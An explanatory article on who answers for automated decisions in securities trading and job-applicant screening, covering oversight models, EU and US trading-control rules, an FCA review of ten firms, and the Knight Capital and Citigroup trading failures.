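# Human accountability for autonomous AI decisions in trading and hiring

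## What changes when a system acts without approval for each decision

Human accountability for automated decisions concerns who must explain a decision and bear its consequences when software made it without a person's prior approval. Securities trading is an early example of organisations giving software the authority to act. Programs send buy and sell orders to exchanges all day, and *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 European Central Bank statement that algorithmic trading accounts for around 70% of orders in some markets. In hiring, employers use screening tools, software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants, often before a recruiter has read anything. Some of these systems learn their rules from past data, and others follow rules that a programmer wrote. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (EDPS, 2025), a briefing on human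 oversight from the EU's data protection supervisor, treats both kinds as automated decision-making because either can make a decision without a person.

### An order and a rejection

On 1 August 2012, an automated router at Knight Capital, a US broker, had 212 small customer orders to fill. Over the next 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. A few days earlier, Knight had incorrectly installed new code in the router. The mistake triggered a defective old function, and the router could no longer detect when it had filled an order.

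Nobody at Knight chose to make the millionth of those trades, and nobody could have considered it in the two-thirds of a millisecond available. The customers had decided to trade, but far less than that, and the engineers had installed code without any particular order in mind.

The second decision is slower, and it is less clear whether a person was involved. Derek Mobley, a US job applicant, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to take in and sort applications. He alleges that he applied for a customer service job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the ruling on whether his suit could proceed, presents this as an allegation, not a finding, and Workday has denied the claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which keeps a record of the case. Still, the judge, Rita Lin, thought that the timing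 and the number of rejections (over 100) supported a plausible inference that algorithms had turned him down automatically, though plausibility is a low standard to meet. Mobley also lists an application to Hewlett Packard that was rejected the following month, which left enough time for a person to have read it.

If the inference about Unum is right, someone chose to use the software and someone decided what would count against an applicant, but the rejection could have gone out without anyone at Unum being involved at the time.

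### Where the human stands

The usual terms describe where a person stands relative to the system's cycle of decisions. With a *human-in-the-loop*, a decision takes effect only after a person approves it, as when a recruiter reads the tool's recommendation before deciding whether to send a rejection. With a *human-on-the-loop*, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, as on a trading desk where staff watch the orders and can stop them with a kill switch. In the third arrangement, which the European Commission's expert group on AI called *human-in-command*, people set only the goals and limits and decide whether to use the system at all, as when a board approves a trading strategy and its maximum loss. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a research handbook, repeats the group's three terms. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, uses a similar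 term, "over-the-loop", for an operator who has strategic oversight but lacks granular control.

People use these labels loosely. The expert group's definition of in-the-loop requires only the ability to intervene in every decision, which is weaker than approval. Buckley and colleagues use "human in the loop" for rules that make named managers in financial firms personally responsible for what their AI does. No one approves individual trades under such rules. A bank and an employment lawyer could therefore agree that a human must be in the loop and mean different things. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the history of the terms and their hidden assumptions, and proposes a new scale of human involvement. Below, in-the-loop means that a human approves each decision.

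Formal arrangements do not settle who is really deciding. The EDPS lists as a flawed assumption the idea that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises it. If the operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it (automation bias), the process is in effect automatic. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to presume that decisions are automated and organise its oversight accordingly.

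Watching from on the loop has its own problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. She concluded that the operator cannot check the rules in real time and can only judge at a higher level whether the results look acceptable. This is plainly correct at 1,500 trades a second. It has less force in hiring, where a trained recruiter can read an application and judge it independently of the score, though recruiters usually lack the time.

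### Four meanings of "responsible"

"Who is responsible?" is a bad question in both sectors because it combines several questions. In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility", and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his scheme to AI systems. Four senses matter here: causing the outcome, having the task of oversight, owing an explanation, and being legally liable.

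*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an employer that asks job applicants to record video answers to interview questions. One part of the employer's AI system transcribes the answers. Another part, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, gives each person a fit score from 0 to 100 percent. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score.

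Suppose an applicant with a cheap microphone and a strong accent gets a low score and is then rejected. A developer who trained the transcription software on too little accented speech at least partly caused that outcome. A technician who monitors error rates and fairness measures, and can stop the system, was responsible for catching such a pattern. The hiring manager owes the applicant an explanation, because communicating with rejected applicants is her job. If the applicant sues for discrimination, the obvious defendant is the company, which is a person only in the legal sense.

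The hiring manager may have only a score to offer as an explanation. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, requires more of an accountable actor, who must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and who may face consequences. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, defines basic responsibility as the ability to explain oneself, and allows only two ways of doing so: a justification (there were good reasons for the act) or an excuse (there were good reasons for being in the state that led to it). "The wind blew me sideways" explains a collision, but it is neither a justification nor an excuse because it leaves out the person's own reasons. "Your score was 41" seems to have the same problem unless the manager can add why that score justified rejecting this applicant.

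The person who caused an outcome and the person legally liable for it can also be different. Porter and colleagues count anyone who was *a* cause of the outcome, even if not the main one, so the developer, the manager and the buyer of the system can all qualify. They treat causation as necessary for liability but not sufficient. However, an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* (2024), which applies a similar scheme to safety-critical systems, allows that this can happen even if the liable party did nothing to cause the outcome. The two claims are consistent if the first means only that somebody must have caused the harm, since the law may hold somebody else liable for it.

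Little of this scheme applies to software. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but cannot have legal or moral duties and cannot be liable or blameworthy. They mark a machine's outputs with a star, as decisions\*, to distinguish them from a person's. "The algorithm rejected you" may well be true as a statement about causes, but it does not settle the questions of explanation and liability.

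When people merge the four senses, they tend to blame whoever was closest to the event. Porter and colleagues call this the "liability sink" and cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, even though the engineering failures were well documented. A less visible failure is to define the oversight task badly from the start. *What's my role?* lists three ways this happens: nobody assigns the task, two people are assigned the same one, or nobody tells the person assigned to it. Gaube and colleagues found a similar problem when they wrote down the roles in their hiring example, which exposed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers.

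### Where the judgement goes

When a system acts without approval for each decision, much of the human judgement moves to an earlier point. People choose the objective, such as filling an order at the best price or predicting who will do well in a job. They choose the data, such as the records of those 1,000 earlier applicants, which brings in whatever was peculiar about that group. They also set the threshold below which an application fails, or the limits within which a trading system may act without approval.

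Each of these choices can affect far more decisions than a single approval can. Suppose 5,000 people apply for a job and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Raising the pass mark from 50 to 60 rejects another 500 of them, and the person who raised it need not have read one application. Knight's millions of unwanted trades resulted from a choice and a mistake. The firm left an unused function in the router, as the SEC found, and then deployed new code badly.

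I think the difference between setting a threshold and deciding a case matters in hiring but matters little in trading. The person who picks a pass mark of 60 judges a whole class of applicants in advance and cannot take account of one applicant's bad microphone. An applicant has a reasonable complaint if nobody, at any stage, considered her in particular. An order for 100 shares doesn't need individual attention, and a firm that controls its total exposure has controlled most of what it cares about.

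The rest of the judgement happens later, in monitoring, appeals and the decision to shut the system down. The EDPS regards oversight during operation as the most consequential kind, because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from a systemic layer, where technical staff look at aggregate results and may redesign or retrain the system, and a compliance layer, where officers enforce legal and contractual obligations. Monitoring aggregate results over days or weeks can prevent future harm, but it doesn't help a candidate who has already been rejected unless somebody reopens her file, and she would normally have to appeal for that to happen.

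### How the two sectors' decisions differ

Trading decisions often have to be made faster than hiring decisions, so the reasons for leaving out human approval differ. Requiring a person to approve each order would defeat the purpose of a fast trading system. A job application can wait for human review, so an employer that automates rejection is choosing to save on labour costs. That may be sensible when thousands apply, but it isn't technically necessary.

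Decisions in both trading and hiring can be hard to reverse. A firm can cancel open orders, but it cannot simply take back a completed trade and has to trade out of the position at whatever price the market offers. By the time Knight stopped, according to the SEC, it held a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, and it ultimately lost over $460 million on them. A rejection is much easier to undo at first. For some days or weeks, the employer could easily put the application back in the pile, but usually nobody has a reason to do so before someone else gets the job, and then it is too late.

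That is partly because of who gets hurt. Knight lost a fortune through its own error, and a firm that stands to lose its own money has a strong motive to build controls even before a regulator asks. Trading failures can also hurt other people, which is one reason regulators ask for controls. When a screening tool wrongly rejects someone, the applicant loses the chance of a job. The employer loses a good candidate without knowing it, and won't notice the loss if it hires someone else who is fine.

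The errors also differ in how easy they are to see. A runaway trading system leaves a position and a loss in the firm's own accounts within minutes, so the firm can tell that something has gone wrong, even if it may not stop the loss quickly, as Knight's 45 minutes show. A wrongly rejected applicant usually leaves no trace. In the hiring example of Gaube and colleagues, the employer measures the time it takes to hire and the later job performance of the people it hired. Neither measure covers good candidates who were turned away, so the system could reject excellent people for years while both numbers looked healthy.

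The applicant is not much better placed to notice. The EDPS points out that people may not know that an automated system made a decision about them. Mobley had to infer it from the time of one rejection and from more than 100 failed applications, and a person with only three rejections could not have inferred it. The employer's technician can learn more by comparing scores across groups of applicants, and may well find that people with a certain accent score lower than they should, but the comparison does not show which of them should have had an interview.

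## How trading firms limit and watch automated orders

People at a trading firm approve the program that sends orders and decide in advance how much it may send, rather than approving each order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires firms in the EU to do this. The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, publishes the technical duties in its Handbook as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017). The US counterpart is Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, from the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or that let their customers do so.

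The FCA's *Technical Standards (Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation) (Organisational Requirements) Instrument 2025* (2025), in force since 23 October 2025, changed only some wording and cross-references in RTS 6's article on annual reviews. The EU markets regulator, ESMA, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) in February. It is not binding, but it gives national supervisors a common reading of the existing duties.

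EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. ESMA considers this definition to cover firms whose traders authorise every order, because the algorithm has still chosen the parameters. An algorithm that only tells a trader about an opportunity is outside the definition, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic either.

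The table shows how the rules divide the work between people and software.

| Step | A person decides | Software does | RTS 6 | Rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | which scenarios to run, and whether the results are good enough | runs the simulations | Articles 5–7 | no specific duty |
| Going live | whether to deploy, and with what first limits | keeps the algorithm within those limits | Articles 5(2) and 8 | no specific duty |
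| Pre-trade controls | the level of each limit, and whether to release a blocked order | blocks orders that breach a limit | Article 15 | (c)(1) and (c)(2) |
| Real-time monitoring | whether to step in | raises alerts within five seconds | Article 16 | (c)(2)(iv) |
| Kill switch | when to use it | cancels open orders | Article 12 | no specific duty |
| Surveillance | whether an alert points to market abuse | scans all orders and raises alerts by the next trading day | Article 13 | (c)(2)(iv) |
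| Annual review | what to fix, and whether to approve the report | runs stress tests | Articles 9 and 10 | (e) |

### Testing and permission to trade

Under Article 5, a firm needs a clear method for developing and testing a trading algorithm before it goes live. The method must ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended, follows the exchange's rules and keeps working in a stressed market. Testing may not ensure all of this, since a test covers only the situations that somebody thought of.

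Conformance testing under Article 6 is much narrower. The firm checks that the algorithm interacts as intended with the exchange's matching logic (the process that pairs buyers with sellers) and handles the exchange's data adequately. The firm repeats the test before each material update and whenever the exchange's systems change materially. An algorithm with a ruinous strategy could pass if it interacted correctly with the exchange.

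A firm must run its tests for unintended behaviour and for stressed markets in an environment separate from its live systems. Article 7 allows the firm to use an environment provided by an exchange or a vendor, but the firm remains fully responsible for the testing.

Under Article 5(2), a person designated by senior management must then authorise the deployment. Before deployment, the firm must also set limits under Article 8 on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it can reach. The European Commission says in the preamble that these limits should be cautious and that the firm should monitor a newly deployed algorithm more intensively, even one that has worked well on another exchange.

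The same discipline applies to later changes. A designated person reviews each material change before it reaches live systems, and the firm records what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it. After a faulty installation like the one at Knight Capital, that record would at least show whom to ask.

A material change is harder to define when an algorithm learns. ESMA includes any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour or risk profile, and it lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. An algorithm that a firm retunes every week could trade quite differently by the end of the year, even though no single adjustment seemed big enough to need sign-off.

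### Limits that block an order

Once the algorithm is live, software checks each order before it leaves the firm. Article 15 of RTS 6 lists the pre-trade controls:

- price collars, which block orders outside a set price range;
- a maximum value and a maximum volume for each order;
- a maximum number of messages, counting new orders, changes and cancellations;
- a throttle, which disables the system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

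The firm must also have market and credit risk limits, and its systems must block any order that risks breaching them.

The US rule is shorter. A broker's controls must reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, orders with an abnormal price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The thresholds apply to each customer in aggregate and to the broker itself. The main change in 2010 was that these checks had to happen before an order reached the exchange. Some brokers had been letting customers trade under the broker's identifier with no checks, known as "naked" access. The SEC cited an estimate that this accounted for 38% of average daily volume in US stocks, although one broker's letter gave a range of 10% to 38%. FINRA's *Market Access*, a summary from the US brokers' self-regulatory body, explains that the rule effectively prohibited the practice.

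None of these rules contains a dollar figure. The US thresholds must be "appropriate", and under RTS 6 a firm bases its risk limits on its capital, strategy, experience and tolerance for risk. People must therefore judge where to set the limit, and ESMA expects the trading, risk and compliance functions to do this together. That seems wise, because the trading desk knows the market best but also makes less money when the limit is tight.

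ESMA requires hard blocks and recommends soft blocks. A soft block is a warning that a trader can dismiss, preferably through a deliberate action such as retyping the order. ESMA counts a block as hard only if a trader cannot override it at the desk. A trader must also be unable to get round it alone, whether by changing its settings or by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

Article 15(6) of RTS 6 lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it. This is the one situation in which RTS 6 requires a person to approve individual orders, and blocked orders are few enough for a person to consider each one.

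The firm must also keep authority over these controls. The US rule requires the broker to keep them under its "direct and exclusive control". The broker can assign some regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is also a registered broker, but it remains responsible for them. A European firm that buys its trading software stays fully responsible under Article 4. ESMA adds that the firm must be able to suspend the trading without the vendor's consent.

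### A runaway algorithm and a $20m cap

Suppose a faulty trading algorithm starts sending 1,000 orders a second, each worth $5,000, for a total of $5m a second. If the person watching needs 30 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and stop the algorithm, it will have sent 30,000 orders worth $150m. An automatic cap of $20m on the total value of orders would stop it after four seconds and 4,000 orders.

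These numbers are invented but not extreme. The SEC made a similar calculation when it adopted its rule. At 1,000 orders a second, with an average order of 300 shares at $20, a fault that went unnoticed for two minutes would let through 120,000 orders worth $720m.

A trader who approved each order in one second would need over an hour to get through the first four seconds of trading. A person can sensibly decide only the $20m limit, and has time to do it properly. The risk manager can compare the figure with the firm's capital, look at what the algorithm trades on a busy day, and write down why $20m is right and $200m is not, so that someone can explain the decision if something goes wrong.

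The cap has to apply to the running total. A limit of $50,000 on each order would have let through every one of these orders, since each was a tenth of that size. ESMA likewise says that when an algorithm slices a large "parent" order into small "child" orders, checking each child order is not sufficient. The firm should also compare their total size with the parent order, so that a looping algorithm cannot keep buying after the parent order is filled. Knight Capital's router had this kind of fault.

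A low cap can also block legitimate trades. If there is good reason to trade $25m on a busy day, the $20m cap stops the algorithm, and the firm loses business while someone arranges an exception. Firms are therefore tempted to set the limit so high that it never blocks an order. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of inspection findings, lists failings that include unreasonable capital thresholds for trading desks and price controls that left out certain aggressively priced orders. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control triggers and to use the counts when they revise it. A count of zero may mean that the algorithm is working properly or that the limit is far too loose.

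An employer could apply the same reasoning to a screening tool. A tool that normally rejects 60% of applicants could stop and alert a person if it rejected 95% in one morning. That would catch a broken tool, but not a working one that rejects the wrong people at its usual rate.

### Harm within the limits

Trading limits have the same weakness. They catch orders that are too large, too numerous or too far from the market price, but orders can do harm without being any of these. The simplest case is a bad strategy. If an algorithm buys $19m of shares at sensible prices and the shares then fall by 10%, the firm loses $1.9m even though its controls worked as designed.

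Trading $20m of a very large company's shares would hardly move the price, but trading the same amount of a small, thinly traded stock could move it a long way. Article 15(4) therefore requires firms to adjust their market and credit limits for price and liquidity.

Limits on separate algorithms can also fail to restrict their combined trading. Ten algorithms capped at $20m each can together sell $200m of the same stock without breaching any cap. A limit on the whole firm's exposure would catch this, and RTS 6 calls for such limits "where appropriate". But a firm's internal controls don't count the orders of other firms, whose algorithms may be selling for the same reason at the same time.

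Manipulation is even harder to catch in advance. An algorithm could make demand look stronger than it is by placing many buy orders and canceling them before they are filled, while selling at the higher price that results. A message limit restricts the number of orders, but checking each order separately will not reveal the harmful pattern, because each one is small and reasonably priced. An algorithm that learns could develop this pattern without anyone programming it.

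ESMA describes firms that use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm then acts on, often with no human intervention. The $20m cap works the same way whatever produced the signal, and the person who sets it need not understand the network. Testing, however, gets harder because the firm cannot try every signal the network might produce, so it has to rely more on its limits. ESMA therefore expects firms to consider the full range of possible signals when setting those limits. The EU's AI Act adds little here for now, since its high-risk uses do not include AI-based algorithmic trading.

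### Watching live orders and stopping them

The trader in charge of an algorithm must watch it while it trades. So must the risk function or an independent risk control function, which must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge what the trader does. ESMA does not accept the head of the trading desk as independent of the desk's traders. It does not accept the IT department either, because IT lacks the powers to challenge a trader.

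Software alerts them to problems, and Article 16(5) allows it up to five seconds after the event to do so. In the invented example, an alert that took the full five seconds would appear after the $20m cap had stopped the algorithm. Without the cap, the algorithm would have sent $25m of orders before the alert appeared. Alerts are more useful for slower problems that no cap has caught, and for deciding what to do after a block. The staff may adjust the algorithm, shut it down or withdraw from the market in an orderly way.

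They can also use the kill switch. Under Article 12, a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel only the orders it needs to. Shutting down the algorithm itself falls under Article 14, which requires firms to have arrangements for doing so without creating disorderly trading. Compliance staff must have either direct access to the kill switch or contact at all times with somebody who has it.

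But if other traders had filled the runaway algorithm's orders immediately, there would be very few left to cancel after 30 seconds, and the firm would own most of the $150m position. That is a good reason to treat the kill switch as a backup for the pre-trade controls. It helps most when an algorithm has placed many orders that nobody has yet accepted.

The firm also runs post-trade controls under Article 17. It continuously assesses its exposure and compares its own trading logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing houses, in real time where they supply those records in real time. The comparison catches errors in the firm's own record of what it owns.

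### The next day and the yearly review

Firms mostly look for manipulation after orders have been placed. Article 13 requires them to run an automated surveillance system that covers all their orders and can replay them. Its alerts must be ready by the beginning of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual. Staff pass suspicious trading to the compliance function, which decides whether to report it to the exchange or the regulator. If an algorithm starts placing and cancelling misleading orders on Monday morning, the firm may not learn of it until Tuesday, after other people have traded at the distorted prices.

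As part of a yearly self-assessment, the firm's risk function writes a validation report on the algorithms, the arrangements for approval and accountability, and compliance with the law. Internal audit, if the firm has one, checks the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies (Article 9). The self-assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months (Article 10). A firm whose busiest moment was 50,000 messages a second, for example, would test at 100,000. The test shows whether the systems can cope with a busy day, but it is less demanding if the firm has had a quiet six months.

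US brokers must also review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply and that the review took place.

### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) is the best recent look at how firms carry out these duties. The FCA chose ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. It read each firm's latest RTS 6 self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and examined particular areas more closely, partly through meetings with the firms.

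All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied these controls on an internal server, so that orders that breached them could not leave the firm's gateway. The firms also introduced algorithms cautiously, releasing them in phases and sending small pilot trades first. Before moving an algorithm that had run for years in one market to another, many firms gave it the same review as a new one. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however minor, and some had a process for finding changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial.

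The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. Some firms had out-of-date policies or unclear deployment procedures, and some had skipped parts of RTS 6 in their self-assessments, such as IT outsourcing and compliance training. Other gaps made it harder to establish who was accountable. In certain cases nobody had clearly defined or documented who owned the pre-trade and post-trade controls, and in others the firm's inventory of algorithms omitted the names of the people approved to operate them. In the invented example, such a firm would have a working $20m cap but could not say clearly who had chosen it.

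Testing was uneven. Firms replayed past periods of market stress, made up scenarios, or did both, and the better ones updated their data soon after each new shock. Other firms' simulations were too simple or covered too few scenarios. Firms that used third-party algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendor had developed them. Some firms tested mainly whether an algorithm worked and relied on surveillance after the trade to detect possible market abuse.

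That makes surveillance and compliance very important, but both had problems. Compliance staff at some firms challenged developers strongly during deployment, but at others they knew too little about algorithmic trading to do so effectively. Some staff also had a weak grasp of how the pre-trade controls worked. Some firms had not invested enough in their surveillance systems, and some had only a few people to investigate a large volume of alerts. Article 13 sets a deadline for producing an alert but no fixed deadline for a person to finish investigating it.

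The review's sample of ten firms is small, and the FCA mostly writes "some" or "many" without giving numbers, so readers cannot tell how many firms had each weakness. The FCA also relied largely on the firms' written accounts of themselves and does not report testing their controls. However, its findings resemble those of a wider exercise on pre-trade controls that ESMA coordinated with national regulators in 2024. Most firms in that exercise also had the controls, but their governance varied and was not always robust.

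The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback. It also asked two of them for attestations, or formal confirmations of compliance, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request that September.

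## Who answers inside a trading firm when an algorithm fails

Some of the ten firms that the FCA reviewed in 2025 had not clearly recorded who was responsible for their trading controls. UK and US rules try to prevent this by linking particular people to a firm's algorithms. The UK rules focus on the senior manager in charge and the staff who approve or monitor an algorithm, while the US rules focus on supervisors, the developers of a trading strategy and the chief executive, who must sign a yearly certificate.

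### The senior manager and the certified approver

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has covered banks and the largest investment firms since 2016 and most other financial firms since December 2019. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold individual bank executives to account.

Nobody can take up a senior management role without a regulator's approval. The application includes a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out the parts of the business the person will manage, and the firm must update it after any significant change. If the statement for a bank's head of equities covers electronic trading, a regulator investigating a faulty algorithm knows whom to question first. But the regime has no senior management role specifically for algorithms. Responsibility for a faulty one could be split among the head of trading,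 who wanted it, the head of technology, whose staff installed it, and the chief risk officer, whose staff approved its limits.

To hold a manager liable for an algorithm's failure under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator has to prove that the firm broke a requirement and that the manager was responsible at the time for the activity concerned. It must also prove that she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach.

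This "reasonable steps" test depends on what the manager did, and the size of the loss doesn't settle it. Suppose a head of trading orders a review of every limit and gets back a convincing report with a mistake in it. If the mistake later costs the firm $100m, she may still have taken reasonable steps. A head of trading who never asked about the limits has a much weaker case, even if the loss is small. The 2013 legislation would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulator in 2016.

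Certification applies to people below the senior managers. The firm, rather than the regulator, must check at least once a year that they are fit and proper for their jobs, and give them a certificate. The FCA's list of certified jobs includes approving the deployment of a trading algorithm or a material change to one, and monitoring whether an algorithm complies with the firm's obligations, but not writing the algorithm. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing certification from the statute and letting the regulators design a lighter replacement.

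Most other staff at these firms must follow a shorter set of conduct rules, including a duty to act with due skill, care and diligence. The FCA can fine an individual who breaks them, so it could in principle fine a trader for carelessness without taking action against the trader's boss.

### Supervisors, developers and a signature

In the US, FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the law. The broker must write down its procedures, put a qualified supervisor in charge of each type of business, and assign every registered employee to a supervisor. The rule is about supervising people, so it covers an algorithm only through the staff who build and run it.

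Since January 2017, FINRA has also required some of those staff to pass an exam and register as securities traders. The requirement covers anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, and anyone who supervises that work day to day. In an example from FINRA's guidance, a lead developer who turns a head trader's idea into a working algorithm must register, but a junior programmer who writes code under the lead developer's supervision does not have to. UK certification, by contrast, applies to the person who approves the algorithm rather than its author.

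Rule 15c3-5 places a duty on the chief executive, who must sign a certificate. No chief executive of a large broker can inspect the code, so they rely on what other people report when they sign.

US law also lets the SEC charge an individual supervisor, but only if someone under that supervisor committed a violation. A technician's honest mistake may not be a violation. In that case it's hard to see how the supervisor could be liable under this provision, however badly the firm had organised the work.

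### Knight Capital: a missed server and 97 emails

The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to a technician who copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had traded and never retested the function. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. On 1 August 2012, orders carrying that flag worked properly on seven servers, but on the eighth they activated Power Peg, which kept trading because the share count no longer stopped it.

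Staff had a chance to catch this before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, a Knight system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The technology team didn't use them to diagnose the problem after the open either.

Once trading began, senior staff could see that something was wrong. Their monitoring screen showed a large volume of positions building up in an account for trades the system couldn't match to customers' orders. The account had a $2m limit, but the screen didn't display limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when volumes were high. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones had come from.

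The firm had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and the technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Disconnecting the router at once would have been a harder decision at 9:35 that morning than it looks now, because the router usually handled 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares and a needless shutdown would have been expensive. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. With such guidance, an employee could have disconnected the router before finding the cause, without risking their career if the shutdown proved unnecessary.

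Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, when the certificate should have stated that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed sub-certifications in a report with a similar error, and they too believed that Knight complied. But the reviews behind all nine signatures did not cover the possibility of a malfunction in the router, the part that later failed.

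Knight also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5m. The firm fixed that system but did not ask more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12m without admitting or denying the findings, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight was the only respondent, so the order did not sanction the technician or any manager, and the chief executive paid no penalty for the defective certificate.

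The $12m penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost on the trades, so the loss was a much heavier punishment. The penalty also did not help other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Some people who traded with Knight got a better price than they would have otherwise, and others got a worse one.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one box

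Knight's people never approved the orders that ruined it. At Citigroup's London broker, a trader approved the disastrous order twice.

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58m. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field. Each unit of the index was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444bn.

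The trader checked the size of the basket in a field that should have multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system substituted a price of minus 1, and the field showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected for a sale of $58m. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list. The most useful warning would have been the one about the basket's total value, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the total. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last box that showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196bn, over 3,000 times the intended amount.

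The software controls worked much better than the approvals, but not well enough. Hard blocks had already cancelled 58 orders worth $248bn. The trading algorithm received $189bn of orders and began to sell them in small slices over the day. Further controls suspended most of these orders, but about $25bn could still trade.

At 09:07 the trader looked at a separate risk screen and saw a large, growing bet against European shares when there should have been a $1.075bn bet that they would rise. The trader found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4bn of shares, about 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first trades, and Citigroup lost $48m.

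Neither monitoring team intervened before the trader who made the mistake cancelled the basket. The desk that normally monitored internal orders was on scheduled leave. Eight minutes before the order, it had handed over to a desk that mainly looked after external clients and did not ordinarily monitor suspended internal orders. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. Its staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and calling other desks to find out the cause. A second monitoring team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

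A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped all of this. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, but nobody had introduced it in London. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and did not review the change until after the incident. Within two weeks of the incident, the firm had added the basket limit and returned the price control to 5%.

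The FCA fined the firm £27.8m. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, fined it a further £33.9m (*Final Notice*, 2024). This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers, one of whose members advised the PRA on the case. Switzerland's stock exchange regulator later fined the firm 500,000 francs (The Standard, *Citi fined by Swiss exchange regulator over 2022 fat finger flash crash*).

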